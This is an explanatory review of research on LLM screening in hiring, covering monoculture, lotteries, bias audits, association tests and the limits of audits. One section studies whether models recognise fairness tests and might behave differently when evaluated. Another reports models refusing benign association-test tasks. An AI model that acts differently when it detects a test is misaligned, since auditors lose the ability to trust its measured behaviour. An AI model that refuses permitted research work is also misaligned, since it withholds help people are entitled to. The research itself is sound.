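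LLMs differ from the pymetrics classifiers in ways that could reduce systemic rejection. Applicants can rewrite a résumé for each job, while pymetrics reused their game results for almost a year. Employers can give the same LLM different instructions, and its answers may vary from one run to the next.

Other differences could make the problem worse with LLMs. Employers that use the same LLM screen applicants with nearly the same system, apart from their instructions, whereas pymetrics usually trained a separate classifier on each client's own staff. A résumé may also give the LLM an applicant's name and graduation date, which the pymetrics games did not reveal.

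Even employers who adapt a shared model may get similar results. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani, Creel and colleagues, 2022) found that training models on the same data reliably made their outcomes more similar. When developers adapted a general-purpose model to different tasks, the similarity depended heavily on how they adapted it.

### Does someone always lose out?

*Algorithmic Monoculture and its Critics* (Hedden and Raghavan, 2026) defends monoculture mainly by arguing that, if the number of jobs is fixed, the same number of people will end up without one whichever models employers use. It examines each premise of the argument that monoculture excludes people unfairly.

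When employers share a model and each accepts everyone above a fixed score, an applicant rejected by one is rejected by all. Opponents of monoculture often start from the premise that this happens whenever employers share a model. But an employer with a vacancy usually wants to fill it, so if the top-ranked applicant accepts another job, the next employer has to take the runner-up, even if both use the same ranking. With 100 applicants and 90 jobs, ten people will be left without a job whether the employers use one model or 90.

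In *Monoculture in Matching Markets*, Peng and Garg (2023) study a market in which employers see only a rough estimate of each applicant's true value. If employers share a model, they all make the same error in an applicant's score. With separate models their errors differ, so a good applicant whom one employer underrates will probably get a high score from another. A shared model therefore leaves out more of the people whom fully informed employers would have hired.

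Using the same model for all employers also has an advantage for applicants. Anyone who scores well enough for one employer scores well enough for all of them, so everyone who gets a job can choose the employer they like best. In simulations with actual LLM scores, Kim and colleagues also found that successful applicants got the best matches when all employers used one model.

Even when the number of jobs is fixed, the number of people who get an interview can vary, because several employers can choose the same person and leave others with none. All three studies of hiring decisions described above measured this early screening stage. The philosopher Kathleen Creel, a co-author of the pymetrics study, regards consideration by a human as an opportunity in itself. She argues that people denied this opportunity by a shared model could reasonably reject the whole system if a cheap alternative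 would exclude fewer people.

Hedden and Raghavan reply that an interview is usually worth little unless it leads to a job, although they concede that it can offer practice and encouragement. They argue that an applicant rejected by a screening program still had a chance before applying, much as a sports team that misses the play-offs had a chance at the start of the season. This is a fair objection to treating a screening rate as an unemployment rate, but it is less convincing if the same program would have rejected the applicant whatever they wrote in the application.

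The number of filled jobs may not be quite fixed either. Hedden and Raghavan acknowledge that some employers could fail to fill a job if many pursue the same applicants. Jobs also differ in quality. If large employers share a model and small ones do not, the people it gives low scores might all find work, but at lower pay.

### Which people lose out

For minority groups, who is left without a job matters more than how many people are. Hedden and Raghavan point out that people can lose out even when employers use varied models that all rate them fairly well. Someone whom every employer ranks second gets no job if each employer has a different favourite who accepts. One might still think that a shared model is more likely to exclude a whole group, because it is easier for one model to be biased against the group than for 90 to be.

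They conclude that the risk depends on the models. If every available model put some group at the very bottom, a shared model would certainly exclude a group, while a mixture of models might not. If no model were that biased, a shared model could not exclude an entire group, but a mixture could do so by chance. If nothing is known about the models, the risk is the same for a shared model and a mixture.

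This reasoning is sound but concerns an extreme outcome, in which all members of a group lose out. Discrimination usually means that a group does somewhat worse, and then it matters most whether the models' biases favour the same groups. Kline and colleagues found that some companies favoured men and others favoured women, so members of each sex had somewhere better to apply. All ten post-trained models in *Monocultural Biases* favoured younger applicants, so an older person would gain little from finding an employer that used a different model. Peng and Garg state that their results do not address racial or socioeconomic biases that monoculture might spread.

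A shared model can also make discrimination easier to find and correct, because investigators have to examine only one model. When employers use different models, the outcome depends on many models and on which employer hires first. A shared model has this advantage only if someone has access to it and the power to change it.

### Chances, and losing year after year

Another argument against monoculture is that when a shared model always picks the highest-scoring applicants, everyone else has no chance. The philosopher John Broome holds that when several people have a claim to something they can't share, such as a donated kidney, each should get a chance that reflects the strength of their claim.

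Hedden and Raghavan doubt that fairness requires this when one applicant is better qualified. They add that even if it does, monoculture may come closer to the ideal. If two applicants deserve chances of 90% and 10%, always giving the job to the stronger one is closer to that than tossing a coin. But this assumes the model has correctly identified the stronger applicant. If the stronger applicant is older, a model that underrates older people could give the job to the weaker one every time.

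The objection closest to cumulative discrimination is that the same people might lose out year after year. Hedden and Raghavan answer that a good model would account for new qualifications and recent work, so its ranking would change. Employers using different models may also reject the same person every year. If one employer ranks three applicants A, B, C and another ranks them C, B, A, then A and C get the two jobs. If both employers reverse their rankings the next year, B still has no job.

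The example shows that the same applicants can be rejected repeatedly even when employers vary. People without a job lack recent work experience, and Bommasani and colleagues cite research showing that long unemployment reduces the chance of later interviews. When every employer uses the same model, someone with a gap in employment can't find an employer that cares less about it. None of the studies described here followed applicants closely enough to measure how often this happens.

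Hedden and Raghavan think perhaps the most compelling objection to a shared model is that it may stop learning about unfamiliar applicants. Something similar happened in the Toma City game, where models kept choosing from the village that had succeeded first. In Hedden and Raghavan's simulations of 100 candidates over 200 rounds of hiring, employers with separate information made better choices overall than employers with the same limited information. Employers did best when they pooled all their information in one shared model, but the researchers doubt that real companies could easily do this.

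Monoculture can also help people with little time or money, because it reduces the advantage of sending many applications. When employers decide independently, each additional application is another chance. In simulations by Kim and colleagues, applicants who sent 30 applications were about seven times as likely to get a job as those who sent one if employers chose at random, but only about twice as likely if all employers used the same LLM. Peng and Garg note that US students who submitted at least 15 college applications were 2.5 times as likely as others to have attended a private high school. Rewarding people who apply more often can therefore favour those who are already well off.

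### Using different models

One remedy is for employers to use different models. *Monocultural Biases* recommends that companies adapt models with their own data instead of relying on the same public datasets, and that regulators measure how closely different employers' biases match.

Having employers use different models helps most when the models' errors are independent. If ten models each underrate different people at random, most good applicants will do well with at least one employer. But if all ten underrate older applicants, those applicants will face the same bias at every employer that uses one of them. The simulations by Kim and colleagues suggest that choosing LLMs from different companies adds only a little to the benefit of using several models.

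An employer may also have to accept a less accurate model. In a simulated job market with 15 employers and 30 applicants whom people had rated, Kim and colleagues found that employers hired the best applicants most often when they used the latest models from several companies. A random mixture of all the models was more varied but did worse, because some were weaker.

Individual employers have little reason to bear this cost to help applicants they reject. Kleinberg and Raghavan showed that two employers can each gain by adopting a more accurate shared model, even though they would hire better people on average if both kept their own, less accurate methods. Separate methods make different mistakes, so one employer can hire a good applicant whom the other missed.

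The loss to employers may be limited. Hedden and Raghavan cite a mathematical result that letting employers choose their models freely loses at most half of the best achievable total welfare, and usually much less. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) concludes that monoculture seems to pose no grave risk to overall welfare in the hiring markets it examines. But total welfare can remain high while one group bears most of the loss, so these results provide little information about discrimination.

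Employers could instead average the scores of several models. In simulations by Hedden and Raghavan with 1,000 candidates, this selected slightly better candidates than separate models did, because averaging cancels independent errors. It doesn't cancel a bias that all the models share. If every employer used the same average, they would again reject the same people, although based on more accurate scores.

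### Choosing partly at random

Jain, Creel and Wilson (2024), in *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely On Machine Learning Should Be Randomized*, propose that employers make some choices by lottery. They build on Broome's view of claims and add that predictions about people are often too uncertain to justify a strict ranking. In a standard income dataset, for example, 95% of people have the same recorded traits as at least one person with a high income and one with a low income. A model that uses only those traits can't distinguish between people who share them, however precise its scores look.

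In their weighted lottery, a person's chance equals his or her score divided by the total score of everyone still in the draw:

wᵢ = cᵢ / Σcⱼ

Here cᵢ is the score of person i, and the sum runs over everyone not yet chosen. After each draw, the employer removes the winner and recalculates the chances. If two applicants with scores of 0.9 and 0.6 compete for one interview, their chances are 60% and 40%. If the same two compete at ten employers that hold separate lotteries, the applicant with the lower score misses all ten interviews only 0.6% of the time. If every employer instead picks the higher score, that applicant misses all ten.

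The drawback is that each employer passes over the higher-scoring applicant 40% of the time, which lowers the average score of the person interviewed from 0.9 to 0.78. How much the employer loses in practice depends on how well the scores predict performance. Jain and colleagues report that many ways of randomising have little effect on accuracy. An employer can also reduce the loss by holding lotteries only among applicants with similar scores.

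A smaller change would be to keep the model's recommendations but have a person read a random 5% of the applications it rejects. An applicant rejected by the models at ten employers would then have about a 40% chance that a person reads at least one of their applications (1 − 0.95¹⁰). The average pymetrics position received 2,404 applications, and the model rejected about 1,000 of them, so a recruiter would have about 50 more to read. The recruiter could also learn from these applications whether the model was rejecting good people.

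A lottery does not create jobs, so if the number of jobs is fixed, it only changes who goes without one. A weighted lottery also does not remove bias from the scores. If a model gives older applicants lower scores, their chances will be lower in every draw, though no longer zero. Employers also have to hold separate draws, because if a vendor held one lottery and sent the result to all its clients, the same people would be rejected by all of them.

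## What fairness audits of current models find

Lotteries and mixtures of models can spread the effects of a biased score, but researchers still have to find out whether the scores are biased, which they do with three main kinds of audit.

A question benchmark puts a fixed set of questions to a model and counts the stereotyped answers. Some questions deliberately leave out information needed to answer them. One asks which of two unemployed people, one Black and one White, didn't work hard enough to keep their job, and the right answer is that nobody can tell. GPT-4 got 98% of such questions right in *Explicitly unbiased large language models still form biased associations* (Bai, Wang and colleagues, 2025). A correspondence audit gives the model identical applications under different names. An association test checks which words or roles a model connects with each group, without asking about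 the group directly.

Correspondence audits of recent models mostly find small gaps, no gaps, or gaps in favour of women and minorities, but association tests often find strong stereotypes.

### Identical résumés with different names

In the audit by Gao and colleagues, fourteen models screened candidates for about 6,000 real entry-level job postings in the US. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, accepted candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often than those with Black names, almost exactly the gap that Kline and colleagues measured among large employers. Of the 13 later models, nine favoured Black names and four showed no clear gap. GPT-3.5-turbo also favoured men, while ten of the twelve later models tested for gender favoured women and two showed no gap.

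The table gives the gaps in percentage points for five of the models. Positive numbers are gaps in favour of White names or men. An asterisk marks gaps that remain statistically significant after correcting for the number of models tested.

| Model | White minus Black | Men minus women |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | +2.12* | +1.92* |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | −1.04* | −2.12* |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −0.37 | −0.03 |
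| Gemma 4 31B | −0.67* | −0.18 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | −0.14 | +0.11 |

The largest reversals came from Llama 3.1 8B, which favoured Black names by 3.01 points, and Claude 3 Haiku, which favoured women by 5.80 points. OpenAI's models went from favouring White names in 2023 to slightly favouring Black names in 2024, and its March 2026 model showed no measurable gap. This may mean developers are getting closer to neutrality, but the audit included only one model from before 2024, and models from the same family can differ a great deal. Llama 3.1 8B had the largest racial gap, while the larger Llama 3.3 70B had none.

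### Why a reversed gap is also unequal treatment

Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers to the two candidates in 3,643 of the 24,024 pairs, or about 15%. A gap of 3.01 points means it chose only the Black candidate in roughly 2,180 of these pairs and only the White candidate in the other 1,460. In each of these pairs, one candidate missed an interview that the other got with the same record. Gao and colleagues conclude that a screener favouring either group fails to treat people equally.

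The reversed gap is hard to justify as compensation for discrimination elsewhere. The people who gain from it aren't necessarily the ones who lost out before, and no one chose its size, which may change with the next version of the model. Discrimination law also protects White applicants and men.

A favourable average for a group can also hide a disadvantage for some of its members. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (Kitahara and Yamaguchi, 2026) cites an audit by An and colleagues that used more than 360,000 randomised résumés and found that models such as GPT-4o gave lower scores to Black men and higher scores to Black women.

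### How much a null result rules out

An audit may find no bias because there is none or because the audit is too small to detect it. Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, took more care than most researchers to distinguish between the two. They sent 40,726 requests to five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, to test whether a pattern Lukk had found in charitable aid decisions also occurs in hiring, lending and medical triage. In Lukk's test, models favoured minority applicants when rating appeals one at a time, but penalised some of them when ranking appeals side by side.

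For each of the three areas, the researchers took 12 profiles and gave each one 40 names. The models rated a profile from 1 to 5, made a yes-or-no decision about it, or ranked it among four. The researchers planned 36 comparisons, which set Black, Hispanic and Asian names against White ones and women's names against men's. At the usual 5% threshold, about two of these would look significant by chance, so the researchers corrected for the number of tests, and none of the differences remained significant.

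Readers can judge such a result only if they know the smallest gap the audit was likely to detect. An audit has an 80% chance of detecting a gap about 2.8 times its standard error, which measures how much an estimate varies by chance. The standard error for yes-or-no hiring decisions was 0.167 percentage points, so the audit had an 80% chance of detecting a gap of 0.47 points. It would easily have detected a gap as large as GPT-3.5-turbo's 2.12 points. The table shows the estimated gaps between Black and White names, with positive numbers favouring Black names.

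| Decision | Estimated gap | Smallest gap with an 80% chance of detection |
|---|---|---|
| Hiring, yes or no | −0.2 percentage points | 0.47 |
| Hiring, rating from 1 to 5 | +0.047 | 0.064 |
| Lending, rating from 1 to 5 | +0.045 | 0.042 |
| Triage, rating from 1 to 5 | +0.003 | 0.026 |
| Hiring, place among four | +0.008 places | 0.074 |

The researchers also planted artificial disparities in the triage rankings to test whether their analysis would find them. The analysis measured a planted disparity of 0.50 as 0.48 and a disparity of 0.25 as 0.19, but it could not distinguish a disparity of 0.10 from zero.

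Finally, they tested whether they could rule out a penalty as large as the biggest one in Lukk's rankings, 0.067 places. After adding 12,000 more ranked applications, they could do so for hiring, where the data ruled out any penalty for Black names above 0.052 places. They could not do so for lending and triage, because the smallest penalties they could reliably detect were 0.132 and 0.232 places. The evidence against a ranking penalty is therefore good for hiring but much weaker for lending and triage.

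The small advantages for Black names in hiring and lending ratings are in the same direction as most of the gaps that Gao and colleagues found. But these advantages were not statistically significant after the correction, and Vohra and Ravikiran do not treat them as established.

A yes-or-no question can also miss differences in how a model rates applicants. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) removed three required qualifications from a software engineer's résumé. The average score from the model MiniMax-M3 fell from 72.0 to 59.5 out of 100, yet the model still shortlisted the résumé every time. A name that lowered this applicant's score by several points would not have changed the decision either. Names can change the decision only for applicants near the borderline, and 12 profiles may include few of them. The 6,000 postings that Gao and colleagues used probably produced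 many more borderline cases, which could be one reason they found gaps.

### When a model recognises the test

A model might behave well only because it has recognised a fairness test. Vohra and Ravikiran checked for this by showing each model, in a new session, a request it had received earlier and asking what the request was for. When the four applications in a ranking were identical except for names that suggested different races, the models called it a fairness or bias test in 89% of open-ended answers and 100% of multiple-choice answers. The models also ranked all four candidates equal every time.

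The models also gave equal ranks every time when the four candidates differed only in a hobby or a neighbourhood, so equal ranks do not show that a model is hiding its preferences. The models were allowed to declare ties, and a tie is the sensible answer for otherwise identical applications. Such a test therefore provides almost no information about bias.

The researchers based their ranking results on disguised comparisons instead, in which the candidates also differed in quality. When the models answered in their own words, they described only 2% of these comparisons as fairness tests, and none of the requests about a single applicant. When they answered multiple-choice questions that included "a test of fairness" as an option, they chose it for 70% of the disguised comparisons. They also chose it for 74% of similar comparisons in which race did not vary, so seeing the option seems to have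 led them to choose it.

The models showed no significant bias even in requests that they rarely described as tests, so their recognizing the tests is unlikely to explain the null result. However, a model's later answers are only a rough guide to what affected its decision.

### The order of a list

In the disguised rankings, the first candidate on the list gained 0.11 places on average. This effect was 0.094 standard deviations, compared with 0.049 for the largest effect of race or gender. The data were not precise enough to show that position mattered more than race or gender.

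Roy and colleagues found much stronger order effects in four open-weight models, but in the opposite direction. When the models compared two résumés, they chose the stronger one more often if it came second. Nemotron-3-Ultra did so 58% more often. When the stronger résumé came first, Nemotron and DeepSeek-V4-Pro picked it less than half the time.

A random order spreads the error caused by list position over all groups, but an alphabetical order does not, because some ethnic groups have more surnames from one end of the alphabet. An employer who pastes an alphabetical list into a chatbot could therefore put a group at a disadvantage even if the model ignores names. Most audits shuffle the candidates, so they would not detect this.

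### The wording of a job advert

Most audits vary only the applicant, but Kitahara and Yamaguchi also varied the job advert. They asked six small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), to rate from 1 to 10 how well a job suited a candidate. The candidates had identical qualifications, and the prompt stated their gender or race instead of suggesting it with a name.

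Some adverts used words like "competitive" and "decisive", which earlier research had linked to male-dominated jobs, while others used words like "supportive". Women scored 6.72 for the "competitive" adverts and 7.53 for the "supportive" ones, a significant difference. Men scored 6.85 and 7.11, which did not differ significantly. The researchers call this a penalty for women, but the wording mostly changed how far the models favoured women. Women scored 0.42 points above men for the "supportive" adverts and only 0.13 points below them for the "competitive" ones.

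For race, the researchers compared adverts that welcomed underrepresented applicants with adverts that stressed "seamless cultural fit" and a polished style.

| Candidate | Inclusive advert | "Cultural fit" advert | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 7.16 | 6.16 | −1.00 |
| Black | 8.45 | 6.25 | −2.20 |
| Asian American | 8.26 | 6.69 | −1.57 |
| Hispanic | 8.38 | 6.41 | −1.97 |

Black candidates' scores fell most, but even with the "cultural fit" adverts they did not fall below White candidates' scores. With the inclusive adverts, White candidates scored more than a point lower than every other group, which Kitahara and Yamaguchi call overcorrection.

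The results were less favourable when the models played job seekers and rated their own interest in a job. For the "cultural fit" adverts, the average rating was 6.88 when a model played a Black applicant and 7.42 when it played a White applicant. A job site that used such a model to decide which vacancies to show people might recommend some employers to Black users less often. These are small models, and a label such as "Black or African American" is a far stronger cue than a name, so the figures don't apply directly to large commercial systems. The results still show that an audit with a single advert can miss biases that another employer's wording would bring out.

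### Models that act as agents

*AgentFairBench* (Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether giving a model more room to act makes its decisions more biased. Three Anthropic models and Llama 3.1 8B made 7,909 decisions about hiring, lending and triage. The models decided immediately, reasoned first, simulated a discussion between an advocate and a sceptic, or could request more information before deciding.

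The first draft of the study appeared to show substantial bias, because the gap between the highest and lowest scores across six groups was about 2.4 times the difference between two runs for the same person. The researchers then realised that this comparison exaggerates bias. The highest and lowest of six random scores are on average about 2.25 times as far apart as two random scores, so a ratio almost as large would be expected even if names had no effect.

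With a corrected comparison, bias did not generally rise as the models got more room to act. Only four of the 34 combinations of model, area and condition showed a consistent difference between groups. All four were in hiring, and in each of them White men scored lowest, 1.4 to 2.7 points out of 100 below the highest-scoring group. In another combination, Black men scored lowest, 4.5 points below the highest-scoring group, but the difference narrowly missed statistical significance.

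In one of the four significant combinations, the model accepted 50% of the White men and 65% of the Black women. The impact ratio is 0.77, which fails the four-fifths rule, although it comes from only 24 invented profiles.

Each decision used a single request to the model, and the model generated the "discussion" within one answer. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about agents that pass real work to one another.

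### What association tests measure

Association tests are based on the Implicit Association Test, which psychologists introduced in 1998. In one version, people sort words and faces by pressing keys, and many respond faster when White faces share a key with pleasant words than when Black faces do.

Bai and colleagues replaced reaction times with choices. They gave eight models a list of words and asked them to write one of two names, such as Julia or Ben, after each word. The score adds the share of Julia's words that fit the stereotype to the share of Ben's words that do, and subtracts 1:

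bias = N(Julia, home) / N(Julia) + N(Ben, office) / N(Ben) − 1

Suppose a model must assign seven words about home and seven about the office to either Julia or Ben. If it gives Julia six home words and two office words, and Ben one home word and five office words, the score is 6/8 + 5/6 − 1 ≈ 0.58. A score of 0 means no association, and 1 means that every word follows the stereotype.

On average, the models showed bias for 19 of 21 stereotypes. In one answer, GPT-4 matched "white" with all eight positive words and "black" with all eight negative ones. Yet GPT-4 had done well on the question benchmark and had shown minimal differences between groups on a set of 70 yes-or-no decisions.

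The researchers then asked GPT-4 to divide two roles between two people. It tended to recommend White candidates for executive jobs and Black candidates for secretarial ones, and to have Ben lead a workshop on management and Julia lead one on weddings. The bias was much smaller when the model judged one person at a time. For example, it said in 91% of responses that women should study science, and in 100% that they should study humanities.

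In GPT-4, stronger associations went with more biased decisions. The odds of a decision against the disadvantaged group were about 2.7 times as high with the strongest possible association as with none, which would raise a 50% chance to 73%. But for this comparison, the researchers put both tasks into a single prompt, and the decisions closely resembled the word lists, so the link to ordinary hiring decisions is probably weaker.

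Later studies have applied similar tests to other models and groups. *Implicit Bias in LLMs for Transgender Populations* (2026) reports that seven models showed no bias when asked directly, but mostly matched negative words with "transgender" and positive words with "cisgender", in both English and Spanish. In *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models*, Jia, Wen and colleagues (2026) found biased associations in all ten models they tested. Stronger associations predicted discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks.

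It is unclear whether letting a model reason before it answers reduces bias. Jia and colleagues found no significant reduction, whereas *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) reports reductions of up to 91% for some models and types of bias.

### Counting the steps of a model's reasoning

In *Implicit Bias-Like Patterns in Reasoning Models*, Lee and Lai (2025) developed a test that is closer to the original Implicit Association Test. They used five models that write out their reasoning before answering. They told each model to sort men's names under "career" and women's under "family", or the other way round, and counted the tokens (words or parts of words) in its reasoning. A higher count corresponds to a longer reaction time in a person.

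OpenAI's o3-mini used 53% more tokens on average when the instruction went against the usual association. DeepSeek-R1 and two other models showed the same pattern in most tests, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet showed the opposite pattern for gender and race. Claude often recognised the Implicit Association Test format, mentioning "IAT" 1,672 times, and frequently refused to answer. Most of its refusals came when the instruction followed the stereotype, whereas most of o3-mini's came when the instruction contradicted it.

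All five models also used more tokens when they matched flowers with unpleasant words and insects with pleasant ones. The token count therefore measures how unusual a pairing is for a model, whether or not it involves prejudice. Unlike a lower score, a longer chain of reasoning does not in itself harm an applicant. Lee and Lai suggest that the extra processing could make a model's reasoning worse when a person doesn't fit a stereotype, but they did not test this on real tasks.

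### Nationality, religion and caste

The résumé audits by Gao, Vohra, Morla and their colleagues varied race and gender but not religion or nationality. Bai and colleagues did test religion. The word lists showed small biases against all three religions tested, and the decisions slightly favoured Christians over Muslims and Jews. Religion and nationality deserve more tests because Le Jeune and colleagues found that models were more lenient than people towards stereotypes about religion and immigrants.

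The evidence on countries is extensive but indirect. In *A Scalable Entity-Based Framework for Auditing Bias in LLMs*, Elbouanani, Tuo and Popescu (2026) had 16 models label sentences that differed only in the country named. The rest of each sentence determined the correct label. For example, a country's funding claims are not credible if they collapse when its partners check them, whether the country is Sweden or Algeria.

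The models gave better labels to Western countries, even when the prompts were in Chinese or Russian. On a scale where 0 is the average country and 1 is one standard deviation above it, Western industrialised countries averaged 0.28 and the Global South −0.05. Sweden scored 0.62 and Syria −0.91. Post-training reduced the bias but did not reverse it. An applicant with a degree from Damascus might suffer from such an association, but the researchers tested statements about countries, not about people.

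Roy and colleagues put Indian names on otherwise identical résumés and found no significant difference in scores or shortlisting between names associated with disadvantaged castes and tribes and other names. Individual scores could still differ widely. One model gave the same résumé 55 points under "Pooja Nadar", a surname associated with a disadvantaged group, and 78 under "Pooja Duraisamy", although both names had scored 85 on a stronger version. Another model gave "Sneha Yadav", whose surname is also in the disadvantaged category, 23 points more than "Sneha Jha". The researchers selected these examples after the test, so the examples are evidence of erratic scoring, not of caste bias.

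### How these results fit together

The difference between the results of association tests and correspondence audits depends more on how much information the model has than on how new the model is. GPT-4 passed one kind of test and failed the other, so newer models do not fully explain the difference. In a word list, the model has only the group and the word to go on, whereas a résumé also includes degrees, skills and previous jobs, which leave less room for an association to affect the answer.

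The format of the question also affects what an audit finds. As in the test on German dialects, a forced choice can make a slight preference look strong. If the same model rates each person from 1 to 5, rounding can hide that preference.

A strong bias in close cases can also produce a small average gap. If names affect decisions only for the 5% of applicants nearest the cut-off, and a model accepts White applicants in that group 20 percentage points more often than Black applicants, the gap across all applicants is only one percentage point (5% × 20).

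Audits also differ in the cues they use to signal group membership. A name is a weak sign of ethnicity, and it may be the cue that developers have tried hardest to stop models from reacting to. A model can treat names fairly and still react to an explicit label, a dialect or a graduation date. This is how a model that favours Black and female applicants can also mark down older ones.

Correspondence audits are better evidence of how current models treat names on résumés, where large bias against women or Black applicants now seems uncommon. Association tests are more useful for finding stereotypes that could matter in other tasks. Researchers could check whether these associations affect hiring decisions by running both tests on the same current models and using mostly résumés near the cut-off, where an association is most likely to change the decision.

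## Why an audit can pass while harm continues

When a model gives the same answers to résumés with Black and White names, an employer may conclude that it is safe to use. The case against that conclusion has two premises:

1. A standard audit tests one model, on one decision, at one time, and changes nothing except the cue to group membership.
2. Indirect and cumulative harm often comes from what the auditor holds fixed or leaves out, such as earlier decisions, later readers and new versions of the model.

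If both premises are true, a model can pass and still contribute to the harm.

Neither premise always holds. Gao and colleagues tested fourteen models, and an impact ratio does not hold qualifications fixed. A biased decision at the start of a chain is direct discrimination, so an audit of that decision can catch it. How much doubt remains after an audit passes therefore depends on what it omitted and whether anyone has found harm in those areas.

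### Differences that the auditor removes

*Counterfactual Bias Testing for Application Tracking System* (2026) points out that a correspondence audit gets its strength from holding every job-relevant detail fixed. But real applications from different groups differ in other ways, and earlier discrimination may have produced some of those differences. An audit that only swapped names would have missed almost the whole gap in the letter experiment by Bohren and colleagues.

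Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) measured how much an audit can miss if it changes only the name on a résumé, in *Before a Human Reads the Name*. They made 12 versions of each of 2,484 public résumés, one for a woman and one for a man from each of six ethnic groups, with the same work history, education and skills. The versions differed in name, title, pronouns and wording, with words like "empathetic" in the women's and "decisive" in the men's. Five LLMs estimated a salary for every version, once as an ordinary recruiter and once as a senior HR expert. In all ten combinations of model and role, the average estimate was higher for men's versions, by 0.98% to 2.82%.

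In a further test with 300 résumés and four models, the researchers varied the wording separately from the name, title and pronouns. Male wording raised the estimate in all eight combinations. A male name, title and pronouns raised it in only four, where they accounted for a third to three-fifths of the gap. An auditor who changed only the name, title and pronouns would have missed the effect of the wording.

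A model may, however, assign a higher salary to a "technical lead" than to a "people manager" because the words describe different work. It might do the same if both were men, so this would not be direct discrimination. It may still be indirect discrimination, depending on whether the wording helps an employer predict how well someone will do the job. Keita and colleagues also assigned the wording by stereotype, so their experiment shows how models respond to such differences but not how often real résumés contain them. The models they tested include GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o mini, which are no longer current.

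Auditors can close this gap by varying the name and the rest of the application separately, ideally with differences taken from real documents. The extra versions multiply the work, and the main experiment alone required 1,490,400 requests. More realistic applications won't necessarily reveal more bias against minorities. Keita and colleagues cite an experiment by Karvonen and Marks in which simple instructions against bias stopped working once the prompts included realistic context. Interview rates were then up to 12 percentage points higher for Black and female candidates.

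### One step in a longer process

Most correspondence audits of employers end at the interview invitation. In *Algorithmic Auditing and Social Justice*, Vecchione, Barocas and Levy (2021) call this a "thin slice" of the hiring process. They cite Rivera's study of elite firms, which identified nine stages and found that privileged applicants had an advantage throughout.

Auditors have good reason to stop before the interview stage, because an extra résumé is a small burden on an employer, but a fake candidate at an interview could take a real person's place. Later stages can offset an earlier bias as well as add to it, so Vecchione and colleagues go too far in concluding that audits necessarily underestimate discrimination.

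An auditor can use software to test a whole hiring process without disturbing a real employer. Zollo, Rajaneesh and colleagues did this in *Towards Effective Discrimination Testing for Generative AI* (2024) for models that summarise résumés for a hiring manager. They generated 250 résumés for a social worker's job and made four versions of each, with a White, a Black, an Asian and a Hispanic name. Five small LLMs wrote summaries, and another LLM played the manager and decided whom to interview.

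ROUGE, a common measure of summary quality, counts how much of a reference summary's wording appears in a new one. By this measure, all five models performed almost equally well across groups, with average scores within 0.02 of each other. Llama-2-7B had the highest score, so a company might well have chosen it. But the simulated manager, using its summaries, interviewed White candidates about five percentage points more often than Black or Hispanic ones. With Gemma-2-2B, the largest gap between groups was under two points.

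One pair of summaries by the model Qwen-2 shows how an audit can pass while harm continues. The summary for "Diego Hernandez" scored higher on ROUGE than the one for "John Harris" (0.42 against 0.33). But it was about a quarter shorter and left out the word "compassionate" and his "excellent" communication skills, and the manager interviewed only John.

The manager in the experiment was a program, and 250 résumés per group are too few to measure a five-point gap precisely. The experiment therefore provides stronger evidence that a quality score can miss a difference that matters to a reader than it does about the size of such gaps in real hiring.

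A test of the whole chain also doesn't show which step to fix. To find out, Zollo and colleagues had Llama-2-7B summarise the résumés without names and gave the names only to the manager. The decisions became much less biased, so most of the bias came from the summaries. Each such check means running the experiment again, and if the last step involves people, as in the iterated audit, researchers have to recruit and pay them.

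### How many cases it takes to find a small gap

Singh, Xia and colleagues (2023), in *A Brief Tutorial on Sample Size Calculations for Fairness Audits*, give a formula for the number of cases an audit needs. With two groups of equal size, it comes to:

n per group = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (σ₁² + σ₂²) / (τ − U)²

The gap the auditor wants to detect is τ, and U is the largest gap the auditor will tolerate, often zero. For a selection rate p, the variance σ² is p(1 − p). The value 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% significance threshold, and 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gap τ.

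Suppose a model accepts 50% of one group and 49% of another. The variances are 0.25 and 0.2499, so to detect the gap the audit needs 7.85 × 0.4999 / 0.01², or about 39,200 people per group. If the auditor tolerates a gap of half a percentage point, the number quadruples.

Pairing reduces it considerably. When the same résumé appears under two names, differences between applicants no longer add noise, and only the pairs with two different answers matter. A standard approximation is:

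number of pairs = 7.85 × (share of pairs with different answers) / gap²

In the audit by Gao and colleagues, Llama 3.1 8B gave different answers in about 15% of pairs. The table uses that share.

| Gap in selection rates | People per group, unpaired | Pairs, if 15% get different answers |
|---|---|---|
| 10 points | 385 | 120 |
| 5 points | 1,560 | 470 |
| 2 points | 9,800 | 2,900 |
| 1 point | 39,200 | 11,800 |

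By this calculation, the 24,024 pairs that Gao and colleagues used were enough to detect a gap of about 0.7 points in that model. The pairs also need to be varied, because an auditor who sends a thousand requests about one résumé measures precisely how the model treats that résumé but learns little about how it treats other applicants.

Pairing works only if the auditor can create both versions of a case. Real applicants have no matching counterpart of another ethnicity, so an auditor calculating an impact ratio from their results needs the larger samples in the middle column. The auditor also needs a larger sample to test whether *qualified* people in each group do equally well. In an example by Singh and colleagues, that test took about 1.6 times as many cases as comparing overall selection rates.

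A gap too small for a large audit to find often matters little to a single applicant, but it can add up across a group. If a model screens a million applications a year from one group, a gap of one percentage point in the interview rate means its members get 10,000 fewer interviews.

### Small groups inside large totals

An audit with enough cases overall may have very few from a particular group. *Size-adaptive Hypothesis Testing for Fairness* (Ferrara, Cozzi and colleagues, 2025) calculates the smallest group in which a test could reveal discrimination. If a model rejects 90% of all applicants, a group needs at least 35 members, all of them rejected, to show a significant disadvantage, because 35 people who each face a 90% chance of rejection will all be rejected about 2.5% of the time by chance (0.9³⁵). If only 20 Roma women applied, the model could reject all of them and still pass the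 test.

Discrimination against small groups is especially hard to find in selective jobs, where the model rejects most applicants. When a model rejects only 30% of applicants, six rejections in a group of ten are enough for an audit to flag a possible disparity.

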